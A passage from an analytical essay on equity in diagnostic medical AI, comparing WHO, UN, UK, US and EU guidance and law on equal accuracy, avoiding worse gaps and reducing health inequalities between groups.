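That proviso is the best argument for withholding. Once a tool is in use, hospitals depend on it, and a regulator can hardly take it away just because the vans never came. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether levelling down might serve as leverage in such situations. Developers could hold back a model's performance for its biggest group of customers, so that the company loses money until it improves the model for everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing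 all marriage licences while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the move because it was temporary and served their cause. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone alike when it closed its public swimming pools, but it did so to avoid desegregating them.

The analogy with marriage licences is weaker in medicine because a couple can marry a few months late, while a year's delay in detecting cancer may do a patient irreversible harm. Purchasers can use payment and contract terms to press for wider access, with less risk to patients than withholding the tool. An insurer can hold back part of its fee until the clinics in poor districts are running, and a health service can require outreach in the contract. Withholding a tool then makes sense mainly when it is unsafe for some patients, which is a reason not to use it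 on them whether or not it affects the gap.

### Patients as individuals or as members of groups

All the versions of the demand so far compare groups, and some people object to that in principle. They argue that a patient goes to a doctor as an individual with a particular disease, and that justice requires the doctor to treat that patient on the medical facts but does not require the averages for two populations to match.

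The US Department of Health and Human Services made an argument of this kind in July 2026, when it ended liability for disparate impact under its rules on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. A neutral practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, said that "civil rights laws protect Americans as individuals" and that the department would not press doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The department argued that rules about effects had given hospitals and others a reason to balance the races to avoid legal trouble.

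This worry applies to diagnostic AI. The developers of the imaginary lung cancer system relabelled patients according to race, so two people with identical scans could get different results. Minimum rate constraints raise the same problem, because Mittelstadt and colleagues put them into practice by adjusting the software's cut-off separately for each group. The worse-off group gains, but a patient just below their group's cut-off could fairly ask why someone with the same score and a different skin colour gets a follow-up appointment.

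The usual reply is that a health service can narrow a gap between groups without sorting patients by group. It can send a testing van to the district with the fewest clinics and test everyone who comes, waive the fee for people on low incomes, or spend more time tracing patients who missed their last appointment. If Black patients more often live far from a clinic, they will benefit more often, along with white patients in the same position. This approach also fits the prioritarian view better than a racial target does, because Parfit was concerned with how badly off each person is. A poor white farmer two hours from the nearest clinic is worse served than a wealthy Black lawyer in a city with three teaching hospitals.

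Need, income and place do not capture everything, though, and this is the best argument for addressing race directly. A measure of need can itself reflect past inequality. The white paper from the NAACP gives the example of software that uses the number of hospital visits to judge who needs care, which makes people who could not get to a hospital look healthy. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same fault in systems that use the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness, and so underestimate the needs of minority patients. A health service that used such measures to target help would miss the people it meant to reach, and without figures by race it might never find out.

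Sometimes skin colour itself is the cause of the problem. Pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, gave readings that were too high for patients with darker skin during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of those patients got treatment late. The error also affected richer patients and patients in well-equipped hospitals. Subsidies for poor districts would not have corrected the readings, because someone had to compare the device's results across skin tones and then fix the device.

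In its policy paper, the NAACP asks for this sort of attention to race. Developers would have to document who is in their data and how results differ by race, as well as by age, place, disability and insurance. Because so many Black women die in pregnancy and childbirth, federally funded maternity programmes would have to show that their AI tools do not reproduce bias. A hospital can meet these demands for testing and disclosure without treating any two patients differently.

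The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether someone discriminated on purpose. A hospital can publish its detection rates by race and send its van wherever clinics are scarcest without giving or denying a patient anything because of race. The two sides disagree when the published figures show an unintended gap that the van has not closed. The NAACP thinks the hospital then has more work to do. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the old regulations covered discriminatory effects as well as discriminatory purposes, and that under the new ones an unintended effect alone no longer makes the hospital liable.

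## What official and professional guidance asks

Most of what governments, health bodies and researchers have written about fairness in medical AI is advice that no court enforces. But regulators borrow its wording, hospitals copy it into contracts, and medical journals require authors to follow some of it. Much of the advice uses the word "equity" without specifying which of the three demands it makes.

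Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018) drew these distinctions more clearly in an early framework, *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*. They separated equal performance, the equal-accuracy demand, from equal outcomes. In the weak form of equal outcomes, which is close to the no-worsening demand, a tool benefits both groups to a similar degree. In the strong form, which is close to the reduction demand, the difference between their outcomes also shrinks.

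Guidance also differs in whether an outsider can check that it has been followed. This is possible only if the guidance names who must act and specifies an action or result that can be verified. Guidance that tells companies to publish their tools' sensitivity for women and for men meets this standard, but "promote equity" is too vague for anyone to prove that a company has not done it.

### WHO and other UN agencies

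WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles addressed to governments, developers and healthcare providers. It followed two years of consultation by a panel of experts. One of the principles is inclusiveness and equity, which some later papers wrongly date to 2025.

Under this principle, WHO asks that AI not encode biases that disadvantage identifiable groups, especially those already marginalised. This is the equal-accuracy demand, and WHO's example is a skin cancer tool trained on images of one skin colour, which may be inaccurate for people with another. WHO also wants someone to monitor whether AI affects some groups disproportionately and makes existing discrimination worse, which is close to the no-worsening demand. Finally, it wants developers to design AI for the widest possible equitable use, including in low- and middle-income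 countries, whatever a person's age, gender, income or ability.

That last request is about access, and a developer who took it seriously would design its system to work with old computers and weak internet connections. But WHO does not specify how wide "the widest possible" is or how much any gap should narrow. A company could sell only to 50 wealthy hospitals and still argue that its costs made wider access impossible.

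WHO's 2023 *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* suggested that regulators could require developers to report the gender, race and ethnicity of the people in their training data, and to make sure the data represent the patients the tool is for. Outsiders can check such reports.

In January 2024, WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, and reissued it in 2025. These models accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images, and many general chatbots now run on them. WHO warned that the best models might be too expensive for many health systems. Among more than 40 recommendations, it asked governments to provide or fund public computing power and datasets for developers who follow ethical principles, and to require independent audits of widely used models after release. The auditors should publish their findings and report effects separately by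 type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

This request is stronger than the 2021 principle because it is easy to tell when a government has failed to require such audits. But an audit that sorts users into groups leaves out people who never use the model. Suppose a symptom chatbot gives equally good advice to its older and younger users, but only one older person in ten has tried it. The audit would show no difference between the age groups, even though most of the benefit went to younger people.

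In 2026, UN agencies issued joint guidelines that cover licensing and differential pricing. Differential pricing means charging poorer buyers less for the same product, as drug companies have long done with some vaccines and HIV medicines. It suits software well because an extra copy costs very little to make, although servers, cameras and support still cost money. The licence determines who may use the software and whether a health ministry may adapt it to local patients and equipment.

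Both measures address a problem that accuracy testing cannot detect, where a tool is equally accurate across patient groups but only wealthy hospitals can afford it. How far they narrow a gap depends on the details. If a company sets one price per country, a private hospital in the capital gets the same discount as a village clinic, and a poor district in a rich country gets none. A price based on the income of the area a clinic serves would better meet the demand that tools reduce existing inequalities, but it is harder to administer. A low price also doesn't help a clinic that has nobody to operate the camera.

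### The UK review of equity in medical devices

The UK has gone further than most countries in examining the subject officially. Its first large inquiry arose because pulse oximeters gave misleading readings for patients with darker skin. In the *Government response to the report of the equity in medical devices* (2024), ministers said that evidence of potential bias in these devices had led them to set up an independent review. Margaret Whitehead, who had defined health inequity more than 30 years earlier, chaired it.

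The panel examined optical devices such as oximeters, AI-enabled devices, and scores that estimate a person's risk of disease from their genes. It argued that unfairness can enter an AI device at any stage of its life, beginning with the choice of which health problems to build tools for. Several of its 18 recommendations concern AI:

- Developers and the NHS should involve diverse groups of patients in designing the tools.
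- Researchers, developers and those who deploy a tool should be open about how diverse, complete and accurate their data are.
- Regulators should get long-term funding to write guidance on finding and reducing unfair bias.
- The NHS should use its purchasing power to favour equitable devices, for instance by setting a minimum equity standard that suppliers must meet before they can join national purchasing agreements.

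The panel mainly asked for equal accuracy, which the oximeters had lacked. The recommendation on purchasing could also improve access, because a buyer as large as the NHS decides which hospitals get a tool. But if the minimum standard covered only accuracy, a supplier could meet it with a tool used only in big teaching hospitals.

The government published the review and its response on the same day in March 2024. It announced that the regulator was asking companies to describe, in applications for new devices, how they would address bias. A company can meet this request without committing to a result. The law firm Freshfields was unimpressed by the response as a whole, noting in *UK government responds to Whitehead Review's findings of systemic bias* that most of the planned action referred to existing programmes or to regulatory changes already on the way. It found this unsurprising because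 ministers had had the findings since June 2023, and it advised waiting for the wording of new device regulations before judging the outcome.

### The National Commission's aim

In September 2025, the UK's medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission's *Summary minutes* describe it as an independent, non-statutory advisory group, so it could recommend rules but not make them. Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye doctor, chaired it, with Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, as deputy chair. According to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), its mission was to help patients benefit from safe and effective AI, support the government's ambition for the NHS to be the world's most AI-enabled health system,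 and attract investment.

MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) sets out 44 recommendations, published on 10 September 2026. In the foreword, the chairs go well beyond equal accuracy by promising to do whatever they can to ensure that AI "reduces inequality gaps rather than worsens them". They want every recommendation read with that aim in mind. They say people want to know how AI will affect everyone, not just the majority.

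The recommendations are mostly about how to regulate software that keeps changing. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, picks out five as key. The MHRA should adapt the device regulations to software, consider regulating products by what they do, match monitoring after sale to a device's risks and benefits, and make it possible to identify which version of a tool a hospital is using. Health organisations should be open about when they use AI in a patient's care. None of the five mentions equity or any group of patients.

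According to HTN's summary of the report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, regulation over a product's lifetime should treat health equity as "a critical aspect of safety and performance". This is the most concrete equity request in the summary. A regulator can refuse a device that is unsafe or performs badly, so if poor performance for one ethnic group counts as poor performance, the regulator could refuse a device for that reason even if its average results are excellent.

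In the foreword, the chairs say they want AI to reduce gaps, but the approach that HTN describes would mainly let regulators require equal accuracy. A tool used only in London's private hospitals could meet that requirement.

The other recommendations could still help narrow gaps if the people who carry them out take the foreword seriously. Version control would show whether rural clinics were running an older and less accurate release than city hospitals. Monitoring after sale could track where a tool is used and on whom, as well as how often it is wrong. HTN also reports that the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. A health service could use the same contracts to agree on a lower price for clinics in deprived areas.

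The Commission also recommends staged authorisation, in which patients could get a promising tool earlier, under close supervision, while its maker gathers more evidence. According to HTN, suitable routes would include partnerships with healthcare providers that can demonstrate they are ready for AI. Those are likely to be hospitals with good computer systems and staff to spare, and Tudor Hart's inverse care law suggests that few will be in the areas with the greatest need. Staged authorisation could therefore widen the gap in access while the early stage lasts, even if the software is fair. The evidence would also come from patients who were already well served.

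This could be avoided if the MHRA required some of the early sites to be in badly served areas and the government paid to make them ready. The Commission's proposed toolbox for assessing readiness might help weaker hospitals prepare, but they would still have to find the money for any extra technicians they needed.

### Can anyone fail to meet the aim?

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance commits ministers politically but does not by itself place any obligation on manufacturers or hospitals. The recommendations that Robinson quotes are addressed to the MHRA and to health organisations, and most are for the MHRA to review, consider or continue something. The MHRA could therefore follow a recommendation to consider a new approach and still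 reject that approach.

The first steps have little to do with inequality. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA will publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and consult on classifying them in 2027. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that a new phase of the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the MHRA tests regulatory ideas with developers, will begin at once. It will look at how to monitor devices after hospitals start using them.

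Even so, each of these could include an equity duty. An update can improve a tool's average accuracy while making it less accurate for a minority of patients, so the guidance on changes could require developers to repeat their subgroup tests before each release. Classification also matters, because a product that nobody outside the company examines before sale gets no independent check of its results by subgroup. HTN notes that the makers of many AI products declare them Class I, the lowest-risk class, and that the Commission thinks some of these need more oversight than self-registration.

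The Commission also wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. The UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* describes these as a way to act decisively when AI falls short of the standards patients expect. HTN's summary mentions fines for manufacturers that break legal requirements. Fines can protect equity only where the law contains a requirement about it, so their effect on equity depends largely on the statutory duties and what the new regulations add to them.

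A supporter of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare could reply that a foreword is the wrong place to look for an obligation, and that a national rule may be the wrong tool. In its summary of responses to a call for evidence, the Commission observed that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation. That view is reasonable for the demand that AI reduce existing inequalities, which is more suitable for a purchaser such as the NHS to make than for a regulator of devices.

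The reply explains why the MHRA should not have to meet the aim alone, but it leaves no one responsible for doing so. The foreword gives no measure of the gap, no list of groups and no deadline. As things stand, if the gap in cancer detection between rich and poor areas grew over the next five years while AI spread through the NHS, no identifiable party would have broken a commitment.

That could change by spring 2027, when the government has promised a full plan with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations. The plan would have to make the aim an obligation by naming a body, most plausibly one that buys or plans NHS services, and requiring it to measure a gap. For example, the body might have to report each year how many people with diabetes in the poorest and richest fifths of areas had an eye examination and then saw a specialist if they needed one. It could then be found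 to have failed if it didn't report or if it let the gap grow.

### Communities and purchasers

The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent organisation that works on ethnic inequalities in health, timed its paper *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* to coincide with the Commission's report. The paper followed a meeting of experts in July 2026. According to the Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), AI across the NHS must embed racial equity, and patients from diverse communities need to be involved early.

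Early involvement can expose problems that accuracy tests miss. Residents can tell a developer that the testing van comes during working hours, or that many of their neighbours do not trust the hospital with their data. A developer who hears this after launch can do little about it. However, involvement does not guarantee any of the three results. A company could consult 200 patients, follow half of their advice, and still sell a tool that widened the gap. To give the Observatory's request force, a purchaser could ask what the developer changed because of the consultation.

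*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) addresses the executives who decide which AI tools a health system buys, uses and monitors. Runquist argues that they have the most direct influence on whether the tools narrow or widen disparities. He recommends that they set up governance before deploying a tool, demand transparency from its vendor, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible.

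Runquist supplies a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase and sample clauses for contracts, and he assigns specific decisions to specific leaders. This makes it easier than with most advice to tell when a hospital hasn't followed it. If a contract requires a vendor to provide results by race and the vendor refuses, the hospital can withhold payment. If the contract has no such clause, the hospital can identify the leader who should have included one. Runquist also considers how his approach holds up as the US government narrows its own requirements, which matters because a contract can demand more than the law does.

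The approach burdens the hospitals with the least money. A large hospital group can assign a team to audit its tools, but a small clinic for uninsured patients may have one person managing all its computers. If both must complete the same audit, the clinic may give up on the tool, leaving its patients without a service that the larger group's patients receive. Runquist therefore proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and for those that treat many patients who cannot pay. He also acknowledges that the evidence on bias is most extensive for Black patients and has gaps for other groups, so a hospital that relied only on published research could overlook many of its patients.

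### What developers should document

Researchers have written another kind of guidance for the people who build and test the tools. It mostly concerns what they should disclose.

The STANDING Together recommendations cover the datasets that AI learns from. Alderman, Palmer, Denniston and colleagues published them in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024). More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 of them voted on draft items over several rounds. Of the 29 final recommendations, 18 are for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them.

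Suppose a hospital compiles 10,000 photographs of the eye for developers to use. Under the first set of recommendations, it should explain where the images came from, whom they represent and who is missing. If it did not record ethnicity for 3,000 of the patients, it should say so and explain why. If all the patients came through a specialist clinic, it should warn that the images leave out people who never get a referral. A company that trains a tool on these images should then identify in advance which groups might get worse results in this particular use, test the tool on each group, and report any differences and how it plans to address them.

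The recommendations are meant to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. They state that no dataset is free of limitations, and that a developer should worry more about a dataset with no stated limitations than about one with several. Giving hospitals credit for honesty gives them a reason to reveal faults in their data that they might hide if those faults meant failing a strict standard. But a company can follow the recommendations with a very unrepresentative dataset, provided it describes the dataset properly.

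*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) sets out six principles and 30 recommended practices, agreed by 117 experts from 50 countries. They cover an AI tool's whole life, from design to monitoring in use. The fairness principle is that a tool should perform equally well across individuals and groups, including disadvantaged ones. *FUTURE-AI* recommends that developers identify likely sources of bias early, collect information on patients' characteristics where they can, and then test for bias and correct it if necessary. It acknowledges that perfect fairness may be impossible and accepts very similar performance instead.

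This is almost exactly the equal-accuracy demand. Under FUTURE-AI's universality principle, developers should also define the settings where the tool is meant to work, test it on data from outside the place where it was developed, and show that it works locally. A developer would have to test in rural clinics only if it named them as an intended setting, and it would have less to do if it named only university hospitals. The principle therefore puts no pressure on a company to serve places it would rather leave out.

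Reporting standards, which list what authors should include when they publish a study, are narrower still. Many journals ask for a completed checklist with the manuscript. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) applies to models that estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease. STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as the trials of eye-screening systems that compare the software's results with those of experts.

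TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items, several of which address fairness. Authors should describe known health inequalities between social groups in the introduction, explain in the methods what they did to make the model fair, report performance for key subgroups in the results, and discuss fairness when they interpret the findings. The item on known inequalities covers the situation before the model was introduced. A paper on an eye-screening model would have to mention, for example, that people in poor districts go blind from diabetes more often. But TRIPOD+AI does not require authors to estimate whether the model will reduce or worsen this inequality.

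STARD-AI adds 18 new or modified items to an older standard for diagnostic studies, after consultation with more than 240 people. Researchers should report how they collected and divided their data, which version of the software they tested and how they evaluated it, and should address bias and fairness. These details help readers judge whether a reported sensitivity of, say, 93% is likely to hold elsewhere. If a study tested the software only on sharp images from one expensive camera, a clinic with a cheap camera will know that the result may not apply to its own images.

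A study can meet either standard while reporting that a tool finds 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another. The standards make such a difference visible, but others must decide whether it is acceptable. They also apply only to research submitted to a journal. A company that never publishes its results does not have to meet them, though a purchaser can refuse to buy a tool without a completed checklist.

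Standards for reporting subgroup results are easier to check than almost anything else in the guidance, because an editor can quickly see that the results are missing and send the paper back. The demand that diagnostic AI reduce existing inequalities appears mostly in statements of purpose, where no one can check it. This is because developers control what goes into a paper, but nobody controls the whole care pathway. A company can therefore meet every requirement that can be checked and still leave access to care as unequal as before, or more so.

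### The texts compared

In the table, "result" marks a request to achieve the demand, even if there is no set threshold. "Evidence" marks a request only for information that would help to judge whether a tool meets the demand. "Means" marks a measure that could help, with no required result. "Aim" marks a stated purpose with no way to check it. A dash means the requests described above do not address the demand.

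| Guidance | Mainly addressed to | Equal accuracy | No worsening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO principle of inclusiveness and equity (2021) | Governments, developers, providers | Result | Evidence | Aim |
| WHO on large multimodal models (2024) | Governments, developers | Evidence | Evidence | Means |
| UN agencies on licensing and pricing (2026) | Makers and purchasers | – | Means | Means |
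| UK equity review (2024) | Developers, regulators, NHS | Result | – | – |
| UK National Commission (2026) | MHRA, government, health organisations | Result | Aim | Aim |
| NHS Race and Health Observatory (2026) | NHS and developers | Means | Means | Means |
| Runquist | Leaders of US health systems | Evidence | Evidence | Aim |
| STANDING Together (2024) | Compilers and users of datasets | Evidence | Aim | – |
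| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Developers and those who deploy tools | Result | – | – |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Authors of studies | Evidence | – | – |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Authors of studies | Evidence | – | – |

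## What binding law requires

Hospitals face no penalty for ignoring WHO's advice on fairness, but they can lose public funding for breaking a civil rights law. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have laws that apply to diagnostic AI, and each puts the main burden on a different party. US civil rights law binds the hospitals and doctors who use a tool, EU law mainly binds the company that makes it, and UK equality law binds the public bodies that buy it. None of the three requires anyone to narrow a gap in access. The UK comes closest, because NHS bodies must consider doing so.

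### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applies this ban to software. Section 92.210 of the rule covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a covered body uses to support clinical decisions. This includes eye-screening systems and paper flowcharts for deciding whom to treat first in an emergency.

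Tools with no connection to clinical decisions fall outside the definition. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, lists scheduling, staffing, supply chains and automated medical coding as examples. Section 92.210 would not apply to software that a hospital used to decide which of its clinics should open on Saturdays, though the software might strongly affect who gets a test.

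The rule binds those who use the tools, which Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* lists as hospitals, healthcare providers and health insurers. In the same rule, HHS decided that Medicare Part B payments, which cover doctors' visits, count as federal assistance, so the rule applies to nearly any practice that treats older patients. It does not apply to a software company merely because hospitals buy its product.

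The general ban on discriminating through these tools took effect on 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, covered bodies have had two further duties:

- **Identification.** They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- **Mitigation.** For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that its use leads to discrimination.

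The regulations do not define "reasonable efforts". HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the department's civil rights office, suggests that hospitals read the published research, ask vendors what inputs their tools use, and keep a register of tools. To reduce the risk of discrimination, they could train staff, audit a tool in real use, or let a clinician override it. Investigators would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice, and would scrutinize a tool that uses race more closely than one that uses age, which more often has a medical purpose. McDermott points out that there is no set interval for repeating the checks.

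The letter's clearest example is an equation that estimates how well the kidneys work. An older version gives a different result depending on whether the doctor enters the patient as "Black" or "non-Black". Studies linked this adjustment to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. A hospital that still uses the older equation must make reasonable efforts to ensure that choosing "Black" does not keep a patient from getting a referral. It could also switch to the newer equation, which does not adjust for race.

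It is less clear whether the duty to identify tools applies to image readers. A skin-cancer tool that receives only a photograph does not take the patient's race as an input, although the photograph shows their skin colour, so on a narrow reading the duty might not apply. However, the letter names the pulse oximeter, which does not take race as an input either, as a device whose risks hospitals may have to mitigate. The civil rights office evidently read the duties more broadly than their wording requires, and a hospital could dispute that reading.

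HHS can investigate complaints, negotiate a settlement and, if that fails, begin the process of suspending or ending a hospital's federal funding. If it finds that a covered body discriminated on one of the six listed grounds, it can order a remedy for past patients and for people who would have been patients without the discrimination. The second group matters for access because it includes people who never had a test. But the six grounds do not include poverty or distance from a clinic.

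Section 92.210 supports part of the demand for equal accuracy. It does not set a maximum difference in sensitivity between groups, and a hospital that makes a reasonable effort to remove the difference can comply even if the difference remains. It also does not require a hospital to buy a tool or to offer it to people who are not yet its patients.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

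Until July 2026, another set of HHS regulations came closer to the no-worsening demand, because they covered disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. They implemented Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any federally funded programme. Rosenbaum (2026), in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, credits compliance with Title VI for decisions such as placing services in underserved communities and paying for interpreters.

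Under the old regulations, if a hospital group closed its only clinic in a mostly Black neighbourhood purely to save money, HHS could have asked the group to justify the closure because of its effect. The same reasoning could have applied to a group that installed a diagnostic tool only in its mostly white suburbs. The regulations imposed a limited form of the no-worsening demand, since they covered race but not income and applied to one funded body at a time.

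The Justice Department removed these provisions from its own regulations in December 2025 and said that its Title VI regulations now prohibit only intentional discrimination (Justice Department, 2025). HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, HHS did not give notice or invite comments beforehand. In 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability, but HHS said it would have acted without the order because it thought such liability raised serious constitutional concerns.

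Rosenbaum, a professor of health law, calls the legal argument for the change a misrepresentation. The statute bans "discrimination" without mentioning intent, and the officials who wrote the first regulations soon after it passed interpreted the word to include discriminatory effects. The government answers that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, so those regulations went too far from the start.

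The July rule removed more than the ban on discriminatory effects. LeadingAge lists two other deletions:

- A funded body that had discriminated in the past no longer has to take affirmative action to overcome the effects.
- The regulations no longer state that a funded body may give special consideration to race, colour or national origin to bring its services to groups that are not adequately served.

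The second deletion directly affects anyone who wants to use diagnostic AI to reduce inequalities between racial groups. A hospital that found that few of its Vietnamese-speaking patients came for liver scans could once have cited the provision when planning a programme for them. Now a hospital that selects patients by race or national origin has lost its clearest defence, and HHS has promised to pursue intentional discrimination, although the deletion does not make every such programme illegal.

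The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Only the government could act on such claims, and it has now stopped. LeadingAge concludes that people with these claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI", though some other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate impact.

### What remains of section 92.210

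Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in effect. HHS also continues to enforce Section 1557. In September 2026, it announced that admissions at Duke University's medical school had violated both Section 1557 and Title VI, though that case did not involve software (HHS, 2026).

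The meaning of "discriminate" has become uncertain. The 2024 regulations under Section 1557 require hospitals to comply with the specific prohibitions in the regulations for four older laws, including Title VI, and do not contain a full list of their own. When HHS deleted the effects provisions from the Title VI regulations, it may have deleted them from Section 1557 as well, at least for race, colour and national origin.

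There are arguments on the other side. The regulations under Section 1557 also contain a general ban and state that the specific prohibitions do not limit it. Rosenbaum, writing before the July rule, describes disparate impact as a core feature of Section 1557. LeadingAge reads the July changes as limited to Title VI. A court could accept any of these arguments and still decide that "discriminate" means the same thing in Section 1557 as in Title VI, because Section 1557 borrows its grounds and enforcement methods from Title VI and other older laws.

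Whether the law covers only intentional discrimination is especially important for diagnostic AI, because software has no intentions. If it does, a hospital that uses a biased image reader in good faith has not discriminated, and it is unclear what risk the duty to mitigate is meant to reduce. The law would probably still cover the kidney equation, since a doctor who uses it is deliberately treating patients differently by race. It probably would not cover the pulse oximeter, whose errors affect darker-skinned patients without anyone intending it, as is the case with most bias in image readers.

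The deletion could also leave some groups better protected than others. The July rule did not change the regulations on age and disability, which have their own effects provisions. On the narrow reading, HHS could still act against a hospital if its tool unintentionally failed older patients, but not if the tool unintentionally failed Black patients to the same degree.

Hospitals can still widen access voluntarily. Another section of the 2024 rule allows them to take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that have limited some groups' participation. Sending a testing van to the areas with the fewest clinics fits this wording well and avoids the department's objection to sorting patients by race. A van reserved for patients of one race would be much riskier legally after July 2026.

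### Disclosure rules and FDA review

A hospital can identify its tools' inputs only if someone discloses them. The federal HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, was meant to provide much of this information. It applies to companies whose electronic health record software is federally certified. Certification is voluntary, but it matters because hospitals have strong financial reasons to buy certified software.

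Under HTI-1, a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified software must let users see 31 facts about the tool. These include whether it uses race, sex or age as an input, how well the training data represent different groups, and how accurate and fair its predictions were in testing. The company must also manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how it does so. A company that does not comply can lose its certification.

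HTI-1 requires disclosure but doesn't require a good result, so a company can report that its tool misses twice as many cases in one group and still keep its certificate. A company that sells a stand-alone skin-cancer app and is not in the health record business has no duty under HTI-1 to publish anything. But a hospital that buys a tool with its records system can use the disclosures to meet its own duty under section 92.210.

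In December 2025 the government proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. Companies must still meet them until a final rule takes effect, so a buyer needs to check the status of HTI-5 before relying on the disclosures. If the requirements were removed, the hospital would still have a duty to identify inputs, but it would have to get the information from vendors by contract, which a large hospital group can do far more easily than a rural clinic.

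The FDA has more direct power over makers, because many diagnostic tools need its authorisation before sale. The legal test concerns safety and effectiveness. In draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommended that makers test their tools on data representing the intended patients and break down the results by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also wanted to know whether results hold across hospitals and types of equipment. Makers may depart from guidance if they can satisfy the agency in another way.

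A recommendation can become binding when the FDA makes it a condition of authorising a device. In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors assess suspicious spots on the skin. The company's trials included few melanomas (the most dangerous common skin cancer) from patients in groups where the disease is rare, such as people with dark skin. The FDA therefore required the company to run further tests after the device went on sale, in patients who better represent the US population. The condition concerned accuracy and did not restrict where the company could sell the device.

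### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software meets that condition.

Article 10 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the tool, to examine the training and testing data for biases that could harm health, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the tool is meant to work and, as far as its purpose requires, reflect the setting where it will operate. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the tool's performance for specific groups where appropriate.

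For example, a company that wants to sell an eye-screening tool for rural pharmacies could not rely entirely on sharp images from university hospitals. It would have to check whether the pharmacies' cameras and patients differ in ways that affect the results. But as with FUTURE-AI, the duty covers only the settings the company itself names.

The assessment body can keep a tool that fails these requirements off the market by refusing to certify it. National authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. This makes Article 10 a stronger demand for equal accuracy than anything in US law, though it does not set a maximum difference in accuracy between groups.

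The Act's other relevant duty, to assess effects on fundamental rights, seems more promising for access. Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must make this assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must describe the groups the system is likely to affect, the harm it could do to those groups, and the steps they will take if that harm occurs. They must then notify the national authority of the results.

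However, Article 27 applies to systems that are high-risk because they appear on a separate list of sensitive uses, not to those that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A hospital that used AI to rank patients arriving in its emergency department would have to do the assessment, but it could buy an ordinary skin-cancer reader without one. Even when an assessment is required, it covers harm from using the system, which may leave out people harmed because nobody offered it to them.

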